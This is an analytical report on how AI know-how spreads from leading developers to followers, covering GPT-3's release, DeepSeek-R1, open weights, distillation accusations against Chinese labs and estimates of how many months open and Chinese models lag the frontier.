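The six-month guess is also hard to fit to the chronology. Six months after May 2020 is November 2020, but DeepMind didn't finish Gopher until December, even with GPT-3 as motivation, and Cottier knew of no other developer that finished a comparable model sooner. The guess makes more sense as the time until someone else realised that scaling was worthwhile, with a finished model following some months later.

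His argument that nobody else was about to make the discovery is reasonable. Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after the paper, although he thought a developer with experience of smaller models might need only four months to build and publish one. A rival that was nearly finished in May 2020 might have delayed publishing to add something new, but it would probably have published within another six months, and none did.

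### Knowing that it works and knowing how to do it

GPT-3's publication showed other developers that a large language model was worth spending millions of dollars on, and it explained how to build one. These two kinds of information probably helped different developers. Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google were held back mainly by not knowing that such models are very useful and improve predictably with scale. The two companies already had engineers who could work out most of the rest.

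OpenAI based its release strategy on the assumption that the trained model would be hardest for others to recreate and that the paper contained no truly novel insight. Some researchers worried about AI risk thought the paper was the dangerous part, because it showed what large amounts of compute and data could achieve. If those researchers were right, leaving technical details out of a paper does little to slow a rich competitor.

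Withholding the paper might not have delayed others much either. The essay *Scaling hypothesis* reports that researchers showed remarkably little interest in May 2020. People with trial access changed this in July by posting demonstrations, which they could have done without the paper.

Cottier's estimates for the technical details are mostly in weeks.

| What developers had or lacked | Who it affected | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
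|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | anyone replicating GPT-3 | saved 8% of total compute | 1% to 20% |
| The same hyperparameters | EleutherAI | saved two weeks | zero to six weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, which OpenAI withheld | EleutherAI | cost two months | one to six months |
| The same code | Meta | cost two weeks | one to six weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | lack of them cost four weeks | one to ten weeks |
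| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, which their developers shared | researchers improving results on particular tasks | saved half a month | zero to two months |

Developers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, before training a model. They usually find good values by running trials on smaller models, so knowing GPT-3's values could save them some of that compute. One researcher at an industry lab told Cottier that the trials take perhaps 10% of a project's compute. Cottier's guess had been 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which comes to 16%, and then halved it to about 8%, because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of other published models. At the cost of Meta's OPT-175B, that is a saving of about $440,000.

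The estimates for code and data are rougher. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their training code for more than a year, mostly part-time, and Cottier supposed that having GPT-3's original code would have saved them much of that time. Removing duplicates from EleutherAI's text took several days, and he assumed that preparing all the data took at least ten times as long.

Cottier is 90% confident that code released long after a model speeds up the leading developers' later models by no more than a month, because they already have their own code. Code for a new result could help them more, especially if it contained a large efficiency gain they hadn't found themselves.

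### How long did developers hold their results back?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after training ended. Cottier guessed that evaluating the model and writing the paper needed about three of those months, so OpenAI could have published about four months sooner. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the delay was deliberate, partly because of concern about the risks of artificial general intelligence, but thought that a matter of months "doesn't really count". The same person described the wait as tense because another lab might have published first.

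DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, a year after it finished training the model, and Cottier thinks it could have done so nine months sooner. Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind published a paper by its ethics team on the harms of large language models at the same time. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier suspects that it delayed the announcement for the same reason. Google may also have held PaLM back for a couple of months, though the only evidence is an offhand remark from someone at an industry lab.

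Cottier believes that the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher both slowed the spread of such models significantly. The argument is stronger for GPT-3. As long as nobody else was about to show that scaling worked, each month that OpenAI waited to publish delayed that evidence by a month, and a four-month delay is shorter than the six months he guesses independent discovery would have taken.

GPT-3 had already shown that such models could be built when DeepMind was holding back Gopher. Other companies finished at least six comparable models before DeepMind announced Gopher, so the delay can only have kept them from learning what DeepMind had learned about training. Some of that may have reached them anyway, since at least two people at leading labs told Cottier that information about unpublished models sometimes reaches their peers elsewhere.

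## How does know-how reach followers now that leading developers publish less?

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that in every later year until transformative AI arrived, that year's top three language model developers would be more closed on average than the top three in 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, the top developers mostly withheld their models' weights but almost always published the models' design and training settings. Cottier thought they published these details partly to make their results credible and partly to attract researchers, who like others to see their work. He expected the value of a technical advantage to outweigh those reasons as models improved.

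The leaders have become much more closed about how they build their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute, citing competition and safety. Anyone can calculate GPT-3's training compute from its paper, but for o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024, Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives only a speculative estimate of 4E+25 FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI started from a particular earlier model. Anthropic still publishes long documents, but on other subjects. Its 145-page *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is about how people abused its model Claude (page count from NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*). OpenAI did release the weights of two models in August 2025, but not of its best ones.

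Cottier also gave a 70% chance that for five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread its own. The forecast has held so far, but because of Chinese companies rather than Meta, the developer he had in mind. Meta did release its Llama models openly, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models. But in April 2026 Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model, although it planned to offer open versions eventually and released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August. Chinese companies had taken over Meta's role before Muse Spark came out. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that every open model discussed as a rival to the best closed ones over the previous year came from China.

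### DeepSeek-R1 after OpenAI's o1

The best-documented recent case of a follower catching up is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 just over four months earlier, on 12 September 2024. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

OpenAI disclosed the general idea behind o1 but not the details of how it was trained. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also showed that o1's scores on hard problems kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. But it hid the model's full reasoning from users, apart from a few samples, and did not say which problems it had trained o1 on or how it had rewarded the answers.

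Attentive rivals had some warning of o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) points to an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and to OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. It also reports that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation when they are used. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the training algorithm it would use for R1, in February 2024, so it was already working in this direction and R1 was not entirely a result of o1.

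DeepSeek still had to find a reward that worked at scale. Its team tried training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and tried searching through many possible continuations, and reported that neither had succeeded. What did work was simpler. The team gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarded it for getting the final answer right and for using the required format. Under GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

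A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model writes one right answer, which earns 1, and three wrong ones, which earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answer's text more likely and the wrong answers' text less likely. GRPO doesn't need the second large network that an older algorithm uses to predict the reward.

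This method alone raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so the team started again, training on a few thousand well-written examples before the reinforcement learning and adding further rounds of training afterward. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

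DeepSeek published R1's weights, a paper describing the method and its failures, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The licence explicitly lets others train their own models on R1's outputs, as the blog post *The License Has a Chinese Co-Author* points out. DeepSeek withheld its training data and code, and within days Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild them. Several Chinese companies then opened their own models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and gave DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. This is the kind of cascade Cottier described for GPT-3, but with months between steps instead of a year or more.

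How close R1 came to o1 depends on the test. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite of benchmarks, R1 started 12.1 points behind. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after OpenAI released the o1 preview. They also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 did best on problems that a program can mark. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4E+24 FLOP, a tenth of its guess for o1. The famous $5.6 million cost covers only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 started from, and not the earlier experiments.

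Some people in Washington think DeepSeek succeeded by copying. Mahmood, a policy analyst, testified to a congressional committee in 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 by distilling an American model without permission. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that its web data contained text written by OpenAI's models but that it had not added such text deliberately. Neither statement proves whether DeepSeek copied. However, OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the service's ordinary replies, and the gain from 15.6% to 71.0% came from the model's own trial and error.

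### Technical reports and open weights

Several companies regularly release strong models with a technical report, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China, and Mistral in France. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish both code and weights. Luong counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

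A follower who downloads such a model skips pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Followers also get design ideas from the reports. For example, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to run by compressing its record of the text it has already processed. In July 2025, Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, whose design is very close to DeepSeek-V3's.

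Open weights do not include the training data, the failed experiments, or chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It is 16 times the size of GPT-3, and few of the people who can download it can run it on their own machines.

Know-how can reach followers by this route, since anyone can inspect the weights, but it is much less clear how far it helps a developer build something better. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could learn what to do from other companies' reports, they could cut most of that experimental compute. Leading developers read the reports too, so a published way to save compute doesn't favour followers in particular.

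The supply of open models also depends on business decisions. Baidu moved towards openness after R1, but Alibaba has shown signs of moving away from it. Open models are also usually not the best available. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a figure that the next section examines.

### How much can distillation help?

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects its answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes far less computation than discovering how to produce such answers.

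The clearest measurements come from R1, because DeepSeek distilled it into models of known size. A version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Epoch AI calculates that matching these results without distillation would have taken several times more pre-training compute for the science questions and several orders of magnitude more for the mathematics.

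That large difference between two tests is a reason not to trust either as a measure of general ability, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although the small models do much worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times, which is roughly the compute advantage that the leading American companies have over many of their rivals.

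A follower also can't pass the leader by this route alone. Training a model to reason over a wide range of tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so the follower still needs the equipment and skill for that. The leader can also cut off the supply by withholding its strongest model or offering it only to selected customers.

### The dispute over distillation

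OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid competitors to use their models in this way, and in 2026 both accused Chinese companies of doing so. In a memo to the US House select committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation", according to excerpts from Reuters reprinted in The News. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026).

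Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. In June it accused Alibaba as well, and by September it was naming at least seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges; the later ones are from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

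| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again, of reselling access |

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax's 13 million exchanges might have yielded 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, the exchanges in the February accusation would have given DeepSeek about 1.2 billion tokens. R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion, so this campaign probably did little for DeepSeek's models as a whole. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have yielded more than a trillion tokens. Exchange lengths surely vary a great deal, but if Anthropic's later counts are right, some followers now have more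 of this material than they can easily use.

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed wrote about the accusations. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) received no answer from Alibaba for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours.

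The Chinese government has replied in their place. In a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims as lacking any evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, and uses it on its own models. It objects to distillation without permission, which the ministry's argument doesn't address.

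The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models appear soon after American ones, presumably because that would leave little time to copy. This defence is weak because copying can start quickly, and a few weeks may be enough to improve a model that is almost finished, though not to pre-train a large one. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

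Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Other researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Greenblatt's result suggests that Claude's text got into the training data, but it doesn't show who collected that text. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that SenseTime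 bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, and a developer can also pick up such text from the public web.

Large-scale distillation is probably happening. Two competing American companies have made similar accusations, and Anthropic says that other firms saw the same actors on their own services. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome as a competitor and a supporter of export controls on chips. Even an exact count of exchanges would only measure how much text the distilling company collected. No one has measured how much worse Qwen or Kimi would be without that text.

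### Staff, leaks and theft

Tacit knowledge spreads when researchers change employers, as Geoffrey Irving did before the work on Gopher. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind. But former employees can't lawfully take code or data with them, and their knowledge starts to become outdated once they leave.

Researchers changing employers probably helps the leaders at least as much as the followers. Epoch AI notes that people also move from poorer labs to richer ones, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The moves are often public, but outsiders can hardly ever tell what a new employer learned from them.

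Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to copy. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model. Both developers had already shared the weights outside the company, and neither model was the strongest of its time.

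In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres while he was involved with technology companies in China. The files contained valuable know-how for training large models, but they were not model weights, and the verdict does not establish that any developer used them to train a better model.

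Other incidents are less certain. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and taken details of its technology, but not its code. American officials also describe distillation as theft. Whatever the legal status of distillation, a company that distils Claude gets a collection of its answers but not its weights.

### What a follower gains from each route

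Closing one route may slow a follower very little, as a simple model shows. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats each route to an adequate substitute for a withheld model as having a constant chance of success per unit of time. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose a developer would need two years on average to build a substitute (a rate of 0.5 a year), one year to get one from a rival's open release (1) and ten years to steal one (0.1). The total rate is 1.6, so the average wait is 12 / 1.6 = 7.5 months. Making theft impossible would lengthen it to 8 months. These rates are invented, and Commey's own are assumptions too, but the model suits a follower who would be content with an older level of ability.

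For that follower, open weights are by far the most useful route. Using them requires no knowledge of how to train a model, and only enough chips to run one. Distillation is the second most useful, because it can make a small, cheap model good at a particular job. The follower has little reason to hire a leader's staff or steal its files when it can download a model instead.

A follower aiming at the strongest models, however, needs several things at once. Commey observes that when all the requirements are necessary, the date depends on whichever takes longest to meet. A developer that needs four months to learn a new method and two years to get the chips would not finish its model any sooner by learning the method overnight. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept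 working.

This follower probably gains most from knowing that a method works, which the leader can't help revealing, and from other followers' published reports. DeepSeek got close to o1 this way and could then continue on its own. Distillation is the next most useful route. It may reduce the compute needed several-fold, but only for reaching a level that somebody else has already reached. Staff movement could rank above both because it is the only route that lawfully carries a leader's unpublished methods, but people mostly seem to move towards the leaders. Open weights provide a starting point and design ideas, though from models some months behind the leaders.

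There is very little evidence that followers have gained from theft. However, stealing the weights of a leader's current model would give a follower more in one day than any other route. The follower would still have to learn how to train the next model.

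## How far behind the leaders are the followers in 2026?

The best open-weight and Chinese models are probably five to nine months behind the best American ones. Published estimates range from about six weeks to ten months, largely because analysts choose different tests and count the months differently.

### Ways of measuring a lag

A leader's lead is the time a follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can observe until the follower gets there. Analysts usually report the lag instead, which is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The two are equal only if both developers keep advancing at the same pace.

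Most estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. As scaling01 explains, the index borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of ability C should then score about

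1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known results at once, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of how the choice of method affects the estimated lag. Released on 16 July, it is the highest-scoring Chinese model in the data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. Its score of 157.3 falls between those of two former record-holders from OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March).

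| Method | Calculation | Kimi K3's gap on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Points at a fixed date | Claude Fable 5's 162.5 minus 157.3 | 5.2 points |
| Months since the leaders passed its level | from GPT-5.4 Pro's release | 4.4 months |
| Months since the leaders last had a slightly weaker model | from GPT-5.3 Codex's release | 5.3 months |
| Months against a fitted trend | from about 10 February, when the trend line reached 157.3 | 5.1 months |

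These results are fairly close. The choice of test matters more, because a developer can be nearly level in one skill and more than half a year behind in another. Using a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated that the same model lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is good at both. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

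ECI scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data Epoch AI published in the spring and 161.7 in September. That 2.3-point change equals about two months of progress at the leaders' recent pace, so a one-month difference between two estimates means little.

### Four months or eight points?

Epoch AI found that open models lagged the leaders by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the same analysis put the gap at 8 ECI points. These figures seem inconsistent, because the leaders' scores have been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points should take 6.9 months. An earlier estimate of 15 points a year gives 6.4 months.

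Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score each time. It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

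Kimi K2.6, the best open model in that analysis, scored 151.6, about 8 points below the record, which stood at 159.4 on 28 May. The leaders first passed K2.6's score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag by actual scores was 6.3 months. If the 5% rule counts K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 1.9 and 2.6 points higher, the count starts on 5 February with GPT-5.3 Codex and the lag is 3.7 months.

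The small remaining difference, between six months and 6.4 months or more, exists partly because progress comes in steps. Epoch AI treats a record-holding model as the state of the art until a better one replaces it, so it counts from the replacement date, which is later than the date when a smooth line would have passed the same score.

Six months is the better figure for most purposes. The 5% rule always counts uncertainty in the follower's favor, so it is more lenient when the data are poor. A model with few test results has a wide margin of error, which makes it easier to count as having caught up.

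### Has the lag of open models grown?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. Its 2026 estimate of four months suggests that the gap has widened slightly, but the evidence is weak. The unrounded 2025 figure was 3.5 months, and four months is well within its 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI also calculated the two averages differently. In 2025 it averaged the time open models took to reach each level of ability, and in 2026 it averaged the lag over days.

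The lag also changed a lot over the nearly three years that the average covers. DeepSeek-V2 counted as level with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The gap averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Cloutier and colleagues, who made the earlier comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with o1, think followers are catching up much faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), they found that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

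Three eras are too few to establish such a rule, and the six-month figure fits it poorly, since the previous era took 8.5 months. The researchers also measure the lag from the release of a model they chose because it opened an era. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released two stronger versions of Opus. The result is good evidence that open developers can match a particular new kind of model within half a year, but it doesn't measure how far they are behind the current leader.

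### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that period was American. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating ECI scores within one point as equal.

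Chinese models lagged by seven months and open models by only three, even though nearly all leading Chinese models were open. The Chinese estimate is higher because it uses a stricter rule for ties and gives more weight to the early period, when Meta was making the best open models and China had nothing comparable. The Chinese lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached GPT-4's level.

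The lag also changes abruptly whenever either side releases a model. Based on the scores in Epoch AI's September data, with no allowance for ties, China was 7.1 months behind on 15 July 2026, when its best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The release of Kimi K3 the next day cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model released, the lag had grown to 5.9 months.

This helps to explain why the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a higher estimate. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the model was the most capable Chinese one CAISI had assessed.

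CAISI's estimate of eight months is credible for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it overstates how far behind China's best model was. CAISI has a stake in the answer, since its parent institute, NIST, describes it as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. However, Epoch AI's scores give nearly the same lag for V4 Pro, which scored 149.2, just under the 150 of GPT-5, released 8.5 months earlier. Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0 and was only 5.0 months behind by the same method. A difference of less than two points changes the lag by three and a half months because V4 Pro falls just short of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 just passes it.

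### A gap of 2.7%

The gap sounds smallest in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. According to the AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7% in March 2026. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1.

These percentages compare leaderboard ratings, and Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, so the difference is about 40 points. Leaderboards of this kind usually work like chess ratings, in which the expected share of wins depends only on the difference:

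1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 0.56

If so, people would prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time. The percentage gap in ratings has no useful meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing the result of any comparison. Nobody can convert it into months without knowing how fast the leaders' ratings rise. The percentage is weak evidence for the "near-parity" in Caixin Global's headline.

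### Cyber abilities

The lag matters most where a model could do serious damage, because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

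The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the tests covered separate hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks. AISI ran the tests itself, so they are better evidence than the gap of four to eight months given in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is a general estimate that relied on other people's data.

Kimi K3 did less well than this trend would suggest. AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and gives credit for how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels. K3's high general score did not carry over to writing exploits, but its lag in time could still be short,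 because the leaders may have gained this skill very recently.

### Do public benchmarks flatter followers?

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train on very similar tasks. If followers do more of this than leaders, their scores will overstate their ability relative to the leaders.

A 2026 analysis tested this with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the delay between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reached several steps 4.3 months after o1-preview. From about 110 such delays, the analysis estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January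 2025 and had grown since.

Several features of the data could exaggerate the gap between open and closed models on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use an outside company that hosts the open model and promises not to keep any data. These hosts sometimes run a model slightly wrongly, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to detect, and this error could not be ruled out. Some of the tests are also only partly private, and the best-known leaks favour closed models. For instance, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were also private, so open models may be weak at reasoning instead of weak on unseen questions.

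Selecting the data also involved judgement. Few benchmarks cover every major model, so Claude Opus 4.7 selected which delays to count, and the authors overruled it where they thought it was too strict.

Even so, these problems probably don't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI also says its own estimate of four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. But the ECI already includes some private tests, such as FrontierMath, so simply doubling the estimate isn't justified.

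The gap may be even wider in practical use, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' set of benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better, and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

### Rivalry among the leaders

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's September data, 17 models set a new ECI record between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median record lasted 48 days. But only nine of the 17 records moved the top place to a different company.

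From the release of o1-mini in September 2024 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI's models led for 596 days and Google's for the other 39. One company can therefore lead for a long time even if each individual model leads only briefly.

Some of these leads are also too small to measure. Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval for its score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. By September the four best models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, were within 1.4 points of one another. The leaders' scores rise by that much in just over a month. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from Anthropic or OpenAI every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one.

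The other large American developers were followers by this measure. Google's best recent model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, Grok 4.6 from Elon Musk's xAI scored 156.2, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than all three, although the margins of error overlap and Flash is Google's line of smaller models. The main gap in the summer of 2026 was between two companies and everyone else, which is hard to see when comparing countries.

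### Models the public can't see

All these estimates compare released models, but a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. DeepMind did this for a year with Gopher. The true lag depends on how long each side waits:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also look at Mythos Preview, a stronger relative of Fable that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally. If training ended in mid-February, as they assume, Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable. If a follower then takes 30 days to release its own model, a five-month gap between the releases means a 7.8-month gap between the ends of training. The 30-day figure is invented, and outsiders rarely know either company's delay.

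Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to scaling01, who estimates its ECI at 161. The best public model that day scored about 156. If staff had the same version that Anthropic later announced, it was about four months ahead of anything the public could use.

A backward-looking lag also does not measure how far the leader has jumped ahead. Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's lag, because K3 had not yet matched much weaker models. To estimate the lead, scaling01 extended the trend line for Chinese models until it reached 161, in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. The estimate is nearly twice the 6.1 months he found by comparing the Chinese and American trend lines backward. It assumes that Chinese progress continues on its past trend, but K3 had just scored above that trend.

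In July, scaling01 also presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished their next models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Both came out in early September, after Epoch AI had collected its data, so the gap in points has probably widened since.

### What range do the estimates support?

| Source | Followers compared with leaders | Basis | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open and closed models | ECI, generous to ties | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, 7 points |
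| Epoch AI | open and closed models | ECI, generous to ties | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Epoch AI | open and closed models | ECI, follower must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
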